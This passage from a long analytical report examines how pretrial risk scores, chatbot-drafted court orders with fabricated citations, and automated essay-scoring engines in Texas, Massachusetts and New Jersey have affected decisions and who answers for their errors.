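Averages can hide opposite effects on different people. An earlier analysis of part of the data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for higher-risk men.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also wanted to know how many individual decisions were wrong. They counted cash bail as unnecessary if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But once a commissioner imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond.

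Random assignment avoids much of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, 750 of whom would not be arrested again if everyone received a signature bond. The researchers never learn that number, but they know it should be about the same in both halves. They can count the defendants who received a signature bond and were not arrested again. If there were 560 without the score and 550 with it, the remaining 190 and 200 must have received cash bail unnecessarily, so the score added ten such errors. If the unknown number were 700 instead of 750, the errors would be 140 and 150, and the difference would still be ten.

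By this method, the score made no significant difference to the commissioners' error rate. Comparing the commissioners with the score alone was harder, because no part of the trial left the decision to the score. In about 9% of cases in the group without scores, the recommendation was a signature bond but the commissioner imposed cash bail, so it is unknown how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated a range, from assuming that all of these defendants would have stayed out of trouble to assuming that none would have.

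Following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the commissioner, even at the end of the range most favourable to the score. For missed court dates and violent arrests, following it would also have led to more errors in total, according to a 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. For new arrests of any kind, the commissioner alone was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better.

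This way of counting considers only what would happen on a signature bond, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if they would also be arrested again on cash bail. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few arrests.

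They also suspect that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. A defence lawyer would not have discovered this by checking every point on the table.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but incarceration did not detectably fall and public safety did not detectably improve. In an earlier version of the study, they also reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The state had explicitly told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021),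 the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's announcement of a talk by Stevenson.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges consistently departed from the scores by being lenient towards young defendants, despite those defendants' high risk of reoffending. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. But age is also one of the most important inputs to the score, so judges who set it aside gave up much of the benefit the state could expect from better predictions.

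Calling this under-reliance would be misleading, because a judge can accept that a 19-year-old will probably offend again and still think that a long sentence is more than he deserves. By contrast, a doctor who rejects a diagnostic program's correct answer has made a mistake, because both are trying to find the correct diagnosis. The *Loomis* court made a related point when it called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, which also has to serve purposes such as retribution and deterrence.

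The Virginia study was observational, so other changes in the state's courts may have affected its results. But like the Dane County trial, it found that risk scores changed decisions without measurably improving safety.

### The case for scores

Judges without risk scores also make predictions, usually by intuition. The Wisconsin court observed that judges often relied on instinct, and correctional officers on habit, to decide questions such as whether to require treatment or how long supervision should last. A points table gives two defendants with the same record the same score, whichever official is on duty. The Dane County results show that this tool did not help commissioners predict better, but they do not show that commissioners predict well.

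A score's errors are also easier to find than a judge's. The news organisation ProPublica could examine COMPAS because the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, were on file. As the Wisconsin court recounts, ProPublica concluded that the tool was far more likely to overstate the risk of black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Nobody can run the same test on a judge's unspoken estimates. A consistent tool will repeat any bias it has in every case, so this advantage depends on someone checking the scores and being able to change the tool.

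Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA in 2014, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. This is somewhat encouraging, but the county introduced other reforms at the same time, and the PSA replaced an earlier risk tool, so the result does not show how much a score helps a judge who would otherwise have none.

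Better software might do more. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have since far surpassed, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners. That result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole case file, but such a model would face the same limit if bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in 20.

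### Who answers for a score

Formal accountability rests with the judge, who gives reasons and can be overruled, but it is hard to enforce in practice. Wisconsin's appeal courts presume that a sentence is reasonable, and a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. That evidence will rarely exist if the judge says the score made no difference.

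Northpointe knew how COMPAS worked but did not have to explain it. At the *Loomis* hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers about the tool and got few answers. The company asked to submit a brief on COMPAS's history and accuracy, and the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson, who had wanted to accept the brief, wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get". The ruling placed new duties on judges and presentence report writers but none on Northpointe. The vendor's own account, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, said the state could continue to use COMPAS.

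Courts might lose little accuracy by insisting on a published formula. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model that used only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that holds generally, keeping the formula secret protects the company's business but doesn't give the court better predictions.

Public agencies make the choices that affect the most people. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012, and four years later the state still had not finished validating it on its own population. With the PSA, local officials decide which scores lead to which conditions, much as a hospital decides when a sepsis score should trigger an alert. Moving a cutoff by one point could change the recommendation for hundreds of defendants. The officials who set the cutoffs are not at the bail hearing to defend them,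 and a defendant there can only ask the commissioner to make an exception.

### Current use

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. Kentucky already required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment when Wisconsin ruled, and Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists Alabama, Colorado, Idaho and other states that use such tools at sentencing. MDRC counts more than 40 jurisdictions that have adopted the Public Safety Assessment, and PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reports a local validation in South Dakota. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

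Dane County decided to produce PSA scores for all eligible defendants in custody before it had the results of its own trial of the tool. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that the change would start on 3 January 2020. The trial's final report came four years later and found no benefit. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use but need not follow.

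## Court orders drafted with chatbots

Judges know that risk scores come from software, but they may not know when a clerk or intern has used a chatbot to research or draft a court order, and the parties usually have no way to find out. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that their staff had introduced with AI. We know more about these orders than about most because a senator asked the judges to explain them.

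### A securities ruling in New Jersey

Shareholders sued the drug company CorMedix, alleging that it lied about one of its products. The company asked Judge Julien Neals to dismiss the case, and he refused on 30 June 2025. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the list of errors in the opinion that the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent the court on 22 July.

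The opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases. For example, it cited a 2007 decision as holding that executives had made misleading statements by certifying their company's reports while knowing of serious control failures, but the court in that case had dismissed the suit. Neals's opinion also attributed invented quotations to other decisions. It also quoted CorMedix's chief executive as saying that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", although nobody had alleged such a statement.

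In all three misstated cases, the company had won, but the opinion presented the case as support for the shareholders. The errors therefore favoured the result Neals reached. One might expect this if someone had asked a chatbot for authorities supporting a conclusion, but Neals has not said what the prompts were.

Lichtman did not ask for a different ruling. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. According to the docket entry, the court had entered it in error. Neals issued a replacement on 19 August. By then, lawyers in another securities case had already cited the first opinion to support their side. They agreed to withdraw the citation after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors. Checking that the opinion existed would not have alerted them to the errors, because a federal judge had issued it.

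### A restraining order in Mississippi

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) reported that his order listed the Mississippi Library Association and a sorority as plaintiffs, though neither had been involved in the case. The order also attributed phrases to the law that do not appear in it. According to Law & Crime, the state's lawyers also said that the order relied on four people's declarations that were not in the record.

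According to the Magnolia Tribune, both sides noticed the errors, and the state asked for a correction, which the plaintiffs did not oppose. On 23 July Wingate replaced the order with a version stamped 20 July and removed the original from the public docket. The new version still cited a 1974 appeal decision that Vance and Bose could not find.

The state then asked Wingate to address the inaccuracies and put both versions on the docket. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he refused on 1 August and attributed the problems to "clerical errors". He relied partly on a federal rule that lets courts correct clerical mistakes and oversights. That rule fits a wrong date or a misspelt name better than missing testimony. If four of the declarations behind an order do not exist, someone has to judge on the merits whether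 the remaining evidence is enough.

### What the judges told Senator Grassley

Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI and called on them to restore the original orders to the docket, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

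Neals replied on 20 October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke the rules of both his chambers and the law school. His ban had been only verbal, so he put it in writing and strengthened his review of drafts. Wingate replied a day later that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a printout of each cited case to the final draft.

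Both judges said an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review. Neither restored the original, because they did not want anyone to rely on a flawed order, but the clerks' offices kept copies. Wingate said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

Neals's claim that the episode was "unforeseeable" is hard to accept, because he already had a rule against staff using chatbots. He had no reliable way of noticing when they broke it. By Thompson's standard for foreseeable mistakes, he was responsible for the missing safeguard, though not for the intern's disobedience.

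Neither judge told Grassley who had posted the draft or whether the judge had read it first. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both signed the rulings. A judge who signed without reading would have failed in much the same way if a careless human had written the draft. If he read it and missed the errors, other judges should worry that they would miss them too.

### Why the usual checks failed

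Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, described how judges normally draft opinions in ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*. The judge discusses each issue with a law clerk, who learns how the judge wants to rule and writes a first draft. The judge then reviews the draft carefully and often edits it extensively. Neals and Wingate said that their chambers also used several levels of review and citation-checking software. By their accounts, neither draft went through any of this review.

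Even a normal review might have missed some of the errors. Citation software can show that a case does not exist, but most of the cases identified in Lichtman's letter were real, and a reviewer would have had to read them to find the mistakes. Wingate's printed cases will make that easier, but reviewers will still have to compare the draft with the case file to find a plaintiff who never sued or a witness who never testified.

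Scheindlin said she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case name or a quotation. A clerk may misread a case, but a correctly formatted citation with a quotation normally shows that the clerk at least opened it, so a judge can reasonably concentrate on the reasoning. A fluent draft is dangerous partly because a chatbot can produce the same citation and quotation without any source, so these details are no longer evidence of careful work.

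The invented quotations in the CorMedix opinion also sounded like things a court might well say, such as "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive". Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, told The Washington Times that users need to learn how these systems can make things up while "sounding totally confident". Neals could not have applied that lesson to the intern's research, because he did not know the intern had used a chatbot. Automation bias may describe the intern's mistake, but anyone who later accepted the draft was trusting the intern.

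### Sanctions for lawyers

US lawyers who file invented citations risk fines and the loss of a case. Under federal procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In April 2026 a New York judge ordered the lawyer Tricia Lindsay to pay $2,500 over fabricated citations in two briefs (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026). Lindsay had said she habitually checked every citation by hand, but the judge found that she obviously had not done so, because any such check would have exposed the fabrications.

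In Aberdeen, Mississippi, lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees filed invented citations. Two of the four lawyers had signed filings without reading them. Judge Sharion Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". According to Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026), the sanctions included fines of $1,000 to $3,500 and a two-year ban from practising in the district.

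Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer in North Carolina, is the closest parallel to the two judges. His opponent, a retired Air Force colonel representing himself, noticed fabricated quotations in a brief. Renfer first told the court he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers was not satisfied and held a hearing in March 2026. Renfer said at the hearing that he had lost an earlier version, "felt panicked" and had AI rewrite it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026) reports that he announced his resignation there before Numbers rebuked him, partly because his first explanation had not mentioned AI.

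Wingate's first explanation also left out AI. When Mississippi's lawyers asked for more explanation, Wingate himself ruled on their request.

Courts do not always punish lawyers for apparent AI errors. In July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan found that government lawyers in an immigration case had cited an appeal decision that apparently did not exist. She warned them but imposed no sanction, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026). It is also hard to compare how often lawyers and judges make such mistakes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, told Grassley in 2025 that it does not systematically track official action over AI in court filings. It also keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw opinions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

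### Whether an appeal is enough

The usual remedy for a bad ruling is an appeal, with good reason. Judges must be able to decide against the government without fear that a politician will question their staff about the drafts. A higher court can also correct an error without knowing whether a judge, a clerk or a chatbot made it. Fines might deter lawyers from taking shortcuts to win a case, but judges don't have that motive because they have no client.

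This defence works less well for the two orders of 2025. In federal court, a party usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and temporary restraining orders are generally not appealable either. CorMedix might have had to finish the lawsuit before a higher court reviewed the opinion. The corrections came because CorMedix's lawyer sent Neals a letter and Mississippi's lawyers filed a motion with Wingate. Those lawyers knew the precedents or the case file well enough to spot the errors.

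In 2025, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the Ninth Circuit, a large federal appeal court in the western United States, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). They can appeal against a result they think is wrong, but are less likely to discover that a case quoted in the order held the opposite of what the order claims. If a chatbot wrote a draft with real citations but weak reasoning, even a good lawyer might see only an unconvincing opinion. Unless the judge discloses that a chatbot was used, the losing side cannot argue that the judge left the decision to software.

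A litigant can also file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, which normally goes first to the chief judge of the circuit. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, told Bloomberg Law that judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers, because ethics rules require judges to be competent and diligent. But the complaint system excludes objections to the merits of a ruling, so a complainant would have to show that the judge had neglected the work. Much of the evidence for that would be inside the judge's chambers.

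Publicity was more effective in these cases. Wingate refused the state's request for an explanation in August but answered Senator Grassley's in October, after press coverage. This accountability is rather accidental, since a senator will not write about every faulty order.

State courts may be getting stricter. In March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking citations that the parties had supplied. Judge Yvonne Campos told a Stanford conference that the ruling put judges on notice that signing unchecked AI work is grounds for discipline (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

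### Guidance for judges

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. In its letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office described the guidance as general suggestions. Under the guidance, judges should not delegate core functions such as deciding cases to AI, and should use extreme caution with novel legal questions. They should verify all AI output independently and remain accountable for it. The guidance recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

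The courts declined to share the guidance document, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), so a litigant who suspects a judge ignored the guidance cannot quote it. InternetUA reports that Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said in September 2026 that further recommendations could follow within a year.

The judiciary of England and Wales first published its guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. They may use AI to summarise text or for administrative work, but the guidance advises against using it for legal analysis, or for research they cannot verify independently. Judges generally need not disclose that they used AI, just as they need not describe their other preparatory work. The comparison is reasonable for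 a summary the judge has checked against the original, but weaker for a draft judgment, because the parties expect its reasons to be the judge's own.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of a chatbot in ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer should waive fees for an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT about the law and included its answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot. It held that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning, called for transparency and verification, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

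The order of events is a sensible test, but outsiders will find it difficult to apply. An appeal court may have only the judge's word, as it did when Loomis's sentencing judge said a risk score had made no difference. In Colombia, the parties could at least see the chatbot's answers, because the judge had disclosed them.

### How often judges use AI

The best available figures for US federal judges come from a December 2025 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers emailed a random sample of 502 judges, and 112 replied.

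| Judges' own use of AI tools in their work | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

Legal research was the most common use of AI, both for judges (30.0%) and for others in their chambers (39.8%). Judges used AI built for lawyers more than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. About one in three judges allowed or encouraged AI in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Court administrators had not offered training to 45.5% of judges.

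Nearly four-fifths of the judges surveyed did not reply, so these percentages could be far from the true figures. The 69 judges who reported using AI are 62% of those who replied but only 14% of those who received the survey. Judges who dislike AI, or would prefer not to admit using it, may have been less likely to answer. The figures for staff are even less reliable because judges can report only the use they know about. Before Lichtman's letter, for example, Neals might have truthfully answered that his chambers banned chatbots.

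Judges who favour the technology object to bans like his. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who uses AI for tasks including first drafts of orders, told Bloomberg Government that courts should "run towards technology, not away from it". Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the survey, tested how much time AI could save on one of his own cases. After writing and releasing 130 pages of findings in the traditional way, he had an AI tool draft findings for the same case. He estimated that with AI the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten.

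Eight months is a large saving for people waiting on a judgment, but the figure is an estimate from a single case. Rodriguez had also decided that case before he saw the AI's draft, so his test could not show whether reading the draft first would have changed his ruling.

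## Automated scoring of school examinations

Software can decide a pupil's mark in a public examination without anyone reading the work, whereas judges at least sign the orders that chatbots draft for them. In England in 2020, exams were cancelled, so there was no exam work to read.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools for the grade teachers thought each pupil would have achieved, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with about 25% the year before.

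Ofqual therefore standardised the grades with a statistical model. For each subject at each school, the model took the results of the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. This fixed how many of each grade the school would get, and the teachers' ranking determined who got them. If the calculation produced two A*s for a class of 20, they went to the two pupils ranked highest. If nobody at the school had recently earned an A* in the subject, the best pupil was unlikely to get one, whatever grade the teachers had estimated.

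Past results are a poor guide to how a small group of pupils will perform. Pupils in classes of up to five therefore kept their teachers' grades, and those in classes of up to about 15 got a blend of their teachers' grades and grades based on past results. Private schools have more small classes, so their pupils benefited more often from teachers' generous estimates.

Pupils received their results on 13 August, and about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government let every pupil have the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. Sally Collier resigned as head of Ofqual, and Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, lost his post.

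The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, which Ofqual could do only by lowering many of the teachers' grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, nevertheless blamed a "mutant algorithm", and Williamson stayed in office for another year.

### How an engine scores an essay

Several US states use software to score pupils' written answers. Texas introduced its software in December 2023 for the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), after a redesign greatly increased the number of written answers. The state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year on human scorers.

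To train the engine, the state collected 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, according to The Texas Tribune. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine, from the contractor Cambium Assessment, measures features such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with others related to meaning, and learns which combinations go with which scores. For essays, it has two models, each trained to predict the score of one of two human readers. Each reader can give up to three points for ideas and two for conventions such as grammar, so the combined maximum is ten.

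Another model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human's. People score the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence, answers with unfamiliar vocabulary, and a random tenth for checking. They do not see the engine's score, so they cannot defer to it, and their score replaces the engine's. In spring 2024, people decided the scores of about 28% of 9.7 million reading and writing answers, and the rest kept the engine's score.

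Essays of eight words or fewer automatically get a zero without human review, as do those copied almost entirely from the test materials. In third grade (ages eight to nine), the length rule gave zeros to 9.6% of essays and the copying rule to 5.4%.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of an engine is how often its score exactly matches a human's, but this treats a near miss and a wild error alike. Testing companies therefore also use quadratic weighted kappa, which squares each disagreement so that large ones count for much more. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose that two engines score the same four essays:

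| | Human score | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Essay 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Essay 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Essay 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact matches | | 75% | 75% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | | 0.875 | 0.10 |

Engine A is one point off on one essay, so its average squared error is 1/4, or 0.25. If it had given the same four scores to the essays in random order, the average would have been 2. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of these numbers, so Engine A's kappa is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. Engine B is three points off on the last essay, so its kappa is 1 − 2.25/2.5 = 0.10.

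On the random sample from spring 2024, the kappas for Texas essays ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, well above the state's minimum of 0.70. But the engine's combined scores for ideas and conventions exactly matched the human ones only 49% to 61% of the time. For ideas in fourth grade, scored from 0 to 6, the kappa was 0.87, though 49% of scores matched, 40% were one point off and 11% were further off.

Much of this disagreement arises because essays are hard to score. Two human readers gave an essay the same score for ideas or conventions only 60% to 74% of the time, and each of the engine's models matched a reader about as often. The engine's average scores were sometimes slightly higher than the human averages and sometimes slightly lower, so it was not generally harsher.

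These agreement statistics are averages, however, and the agency excluded the automatic zeros from them. A high kappa is therefore no evidence that the zeros were right.

An average is also weak evidence about any one pupil. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, argue that software should generally not make high-impact decisions about a person when it is very uncertain. Texas partly meets this standard by sending low-confidence answers to people, but its threshold selects a fixed tenth of answers, even if others are also doubtful.

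### A fault in Massachusetts

An average can also hide a rare but serious fault. In 2025, scoring software in Massachusetts misscored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the state's MCAS tests, an average of nearly ten in each of the 145 affected districts. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that pupils' scores did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two scores were off by one or two points, and she gave six out of seven to the third essay, which had originally received zero.

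The state blamed a temporary technical issue. Its contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. People had already been checking 10% of essays against the software's scores. If those essays were chosen at random, about 140 of the 75,000 checked should have been faulty. Even if all 1,400 faulty essays had lost six points each, the overall kappa would have fallen by less than 0.01, assuming that scores were spread about as widely as those for ideas in Texas. The teacher knew her pupils and had only one class's essays to compare.

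Massachusetts caught the error because it sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems, but this safeguard works only if someone rereads the essays during the summer holidays.

### Zeros in Texas

More written answers in Texas scored zero in December 2023, when the scoring engine was new, than a year earlier, and the first complaint was about these zeros. The state said the increase occurred because most pupils who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score, and because the redesigned test gives zero to answers without coherent structure or evidence, whereas previously only blank answers got zero. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from the regional education service centre ESC Region 13, defended the zeros on the grounds that pupils had written off-topic answers or had not answered the question.

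The explanation about retakes does not fit the Lewisville district, where some pupils take the test for the first time in December and the superintendent also saw a "drastic increase" in zeros. The new scoring rules could still explain the increase. Because the rules and the engine were both new, nobody can tell from the count of zeros which was responsible. The agency could find out by having people reread a random sample of the zeros, including the automatic ones.

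### What rescored essays can show

Texas school districts began to request human rescoring of computer-graded STAAR tests. In 2025, Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% received higher scores (Longview News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). Arlington submitted 4,370 requests that summer, and in early results, scores rose on 25% of the tests in grades 3 to 8 (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*). Statewide, requests on reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (KSAT, *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading*, 2026).

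Districts submit the tests they think will gain from rescoring, so the results do not show that the engine gets a third of all essays wrong. Districts' methods for choosing tests also differ widely. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives examples from around San Antonio. One district submitted four tests and three scores rose, while another submitted 60 and only three reached a higher performance level. In a third district, results changed for 29% of the tests submitted from grades 3 to 8 but only 8% of those in high school English.

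Rescoring in Texas can also raise a score but cannot lower it. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human readers gave different scores for ideas on 41% to 51% of essays. If about half of those differences favoured the pupil, rereading a random batch would have raised 20% to 25% of the scores for ideas, even though the engine was no harsher than the readers on average. In 2026, about 21% of rescoring requests statewide led to a higher score, which is therefore not evidence that the engine scores harshly.

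People had given the original scores for 42% of the tests whose scores were corrected upward in 2026, so critics cannot blame the scoring engine for every correction. That share is surprisingly large, given that people normally score only a little over a quarter of answers. It does not prove that people score worse than the engine, because they get the answers that are hardest for it to score.

State officials stress that the corrected scores are a tiny fraction of all tests. In 2026 there were 13,300 corrections among 3.2 million tests, or about 0.4%. That figure is a minimum for the share of tests a second reader would have raised. Treating it as the error rate assumes that every essay nobody reread was scored correctly.

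In 2025, scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent for rescoring, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of rescored third-grade tests went up. Districts also picked promising tests in other grades, with much less success, so selection probably doesn't fully explain the third-grade gains. The engine, or the people it learned from, may have scored that year's third-grade essays incorrectly. The rule on very short answers is unlikely to explain a four-point gain, since scorers would rarely give an eight-word answer that many points.

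A group of Texas school districts challenged the state's automated scoring engine in court, seeking to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the 2024 tests. They lost in July 2025. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals noted that the state had called testing experts and the districts had called none. The court added that a changed score shows that the engine and a person disagreed, but not necessarily which was "right".

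That is a fair point about a single essay, because another reader might disagree with both scores. It is less convincing as a defence of the engine, because Texas trains the engine to give the score a person would give. The state also lets a human score replace the engine's when an answer goes to a person during the original scoring. If people regularly correct the engine in the same direction, it has failed by the standard Texas set for it.

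### Who gets a second reading

A district must file the rescore request and pay $50 for each test whose score does not improve. Parents can also ask for a rescore, but Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, thought parents at his school, where most pupils come from low-income families, were unlikely to risk the money. His district requested 59 rescores. Twenty-two scores rose, and seven pupils went from failing the English test to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

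At Dallas's 2026 success rate of 34%, the district would pay about $97 for every score it raised. At the statewide rate of 21%, each raised score would cost about $190. Fees for all unsuccessful requests that year would total about $2.6 million. This money would come out of school budgets and offset part of what the state saves on human scorers.

Districts also have their own reasons for choosing which pupils' tests to have rescored. School ratings depend on how many pupils reach certain performance levels, so a district has reason to pay $50 to rescore a test just below a level, but usually not one far below it. The North East district in San Antonio requested no rescores because it decided they would not help its scores or campus ratings. A pupil there who deserved two more points, but not a new level, would have needed a parent to request a rescore.

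Texas has since removed some of the cost of challenging a score. Since December 2025, people have rescored essays without a request when a pupil is within one point of the next level (Texas Education Agency (2026)). A new law requires this only from the 2027–28 school year. The policy helps pupils whose families would never have asked for a rescore. It also left some districts with money to contest more tests, and one of them submitted those that were two points short. Since spring 2026, districts have also been able to download pupils' written answers, so teachers can read an essay before deciding whether to challenge its score.

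### New Jersey's first year

New Jersey introduced new tests from Cambium in spring 2026, under a two-year contract worth $58.7 million. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the company expected people to score about 25% of responses and software to score the rest. This was a smaller share for software than the year before, when it alone had scored about 90% of essays. Around 2016, a person and a machine had both scored every essay, with a second person added if the two scores differed widely.

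The president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union wanted a person to reassess the writing of any pupil who failed, but the state's rule is much narrower. A person rereads the writing automatically only if the pupil is within two points of the proficiency cut-off and got the lowest possible score on both parts of the marking scheme, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A pupil just as close to passing whose essay got a low score, but not the lowest, does not qualify for this automatic rereading. The department advises families with questions about a result to contact the school.

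About 51% of pupils met the state's expectations in English and 42% in maths, according to Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026). The maths tests contain no essays. In Newark, the share meeting the English standard fell from 41.7% to 35.7%, but nobody can attribute this to the engine, because the state changed the questions, the standards and the passing scores at the same time. New Jersey would need to publish comparisons with human readers, as Texas has done, to show whether the engine scored accurately.

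In the first year of software scoring, districts waited until 18 September for scores from tests taken in April and May, while officials set the new passing scores. The state has promised the 2027 results by 30 June.

### Who answers to the pupil

A pupil who doubts an essay score will probably ask a teacher, who did not mark the essay and cannot explain how the engine scored it. The district can request a rescore but does not control the software. The contractor knows most about how the engine works but answers to the state agency that hired it. Responsibility for the score therefore falls to the agency, which chose the engine, approved its accuracy and set the rules for human review.

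In Massachusetts, this chain worked after a teacher complained, and the contractor had to correct its mistakes. In Texas, the agency is harder to hold to account. The appeal court ruled that the education commissioner was immune from the districts' lawsuit because he had not broken the law, which does not say whether people or machines should score the tests. A rescore may correct a result without anyone having to explain the first score. A pupil with a low essay score has only a number and no allegation to contest, unlike a student accused of misconduct because of an AI detector.

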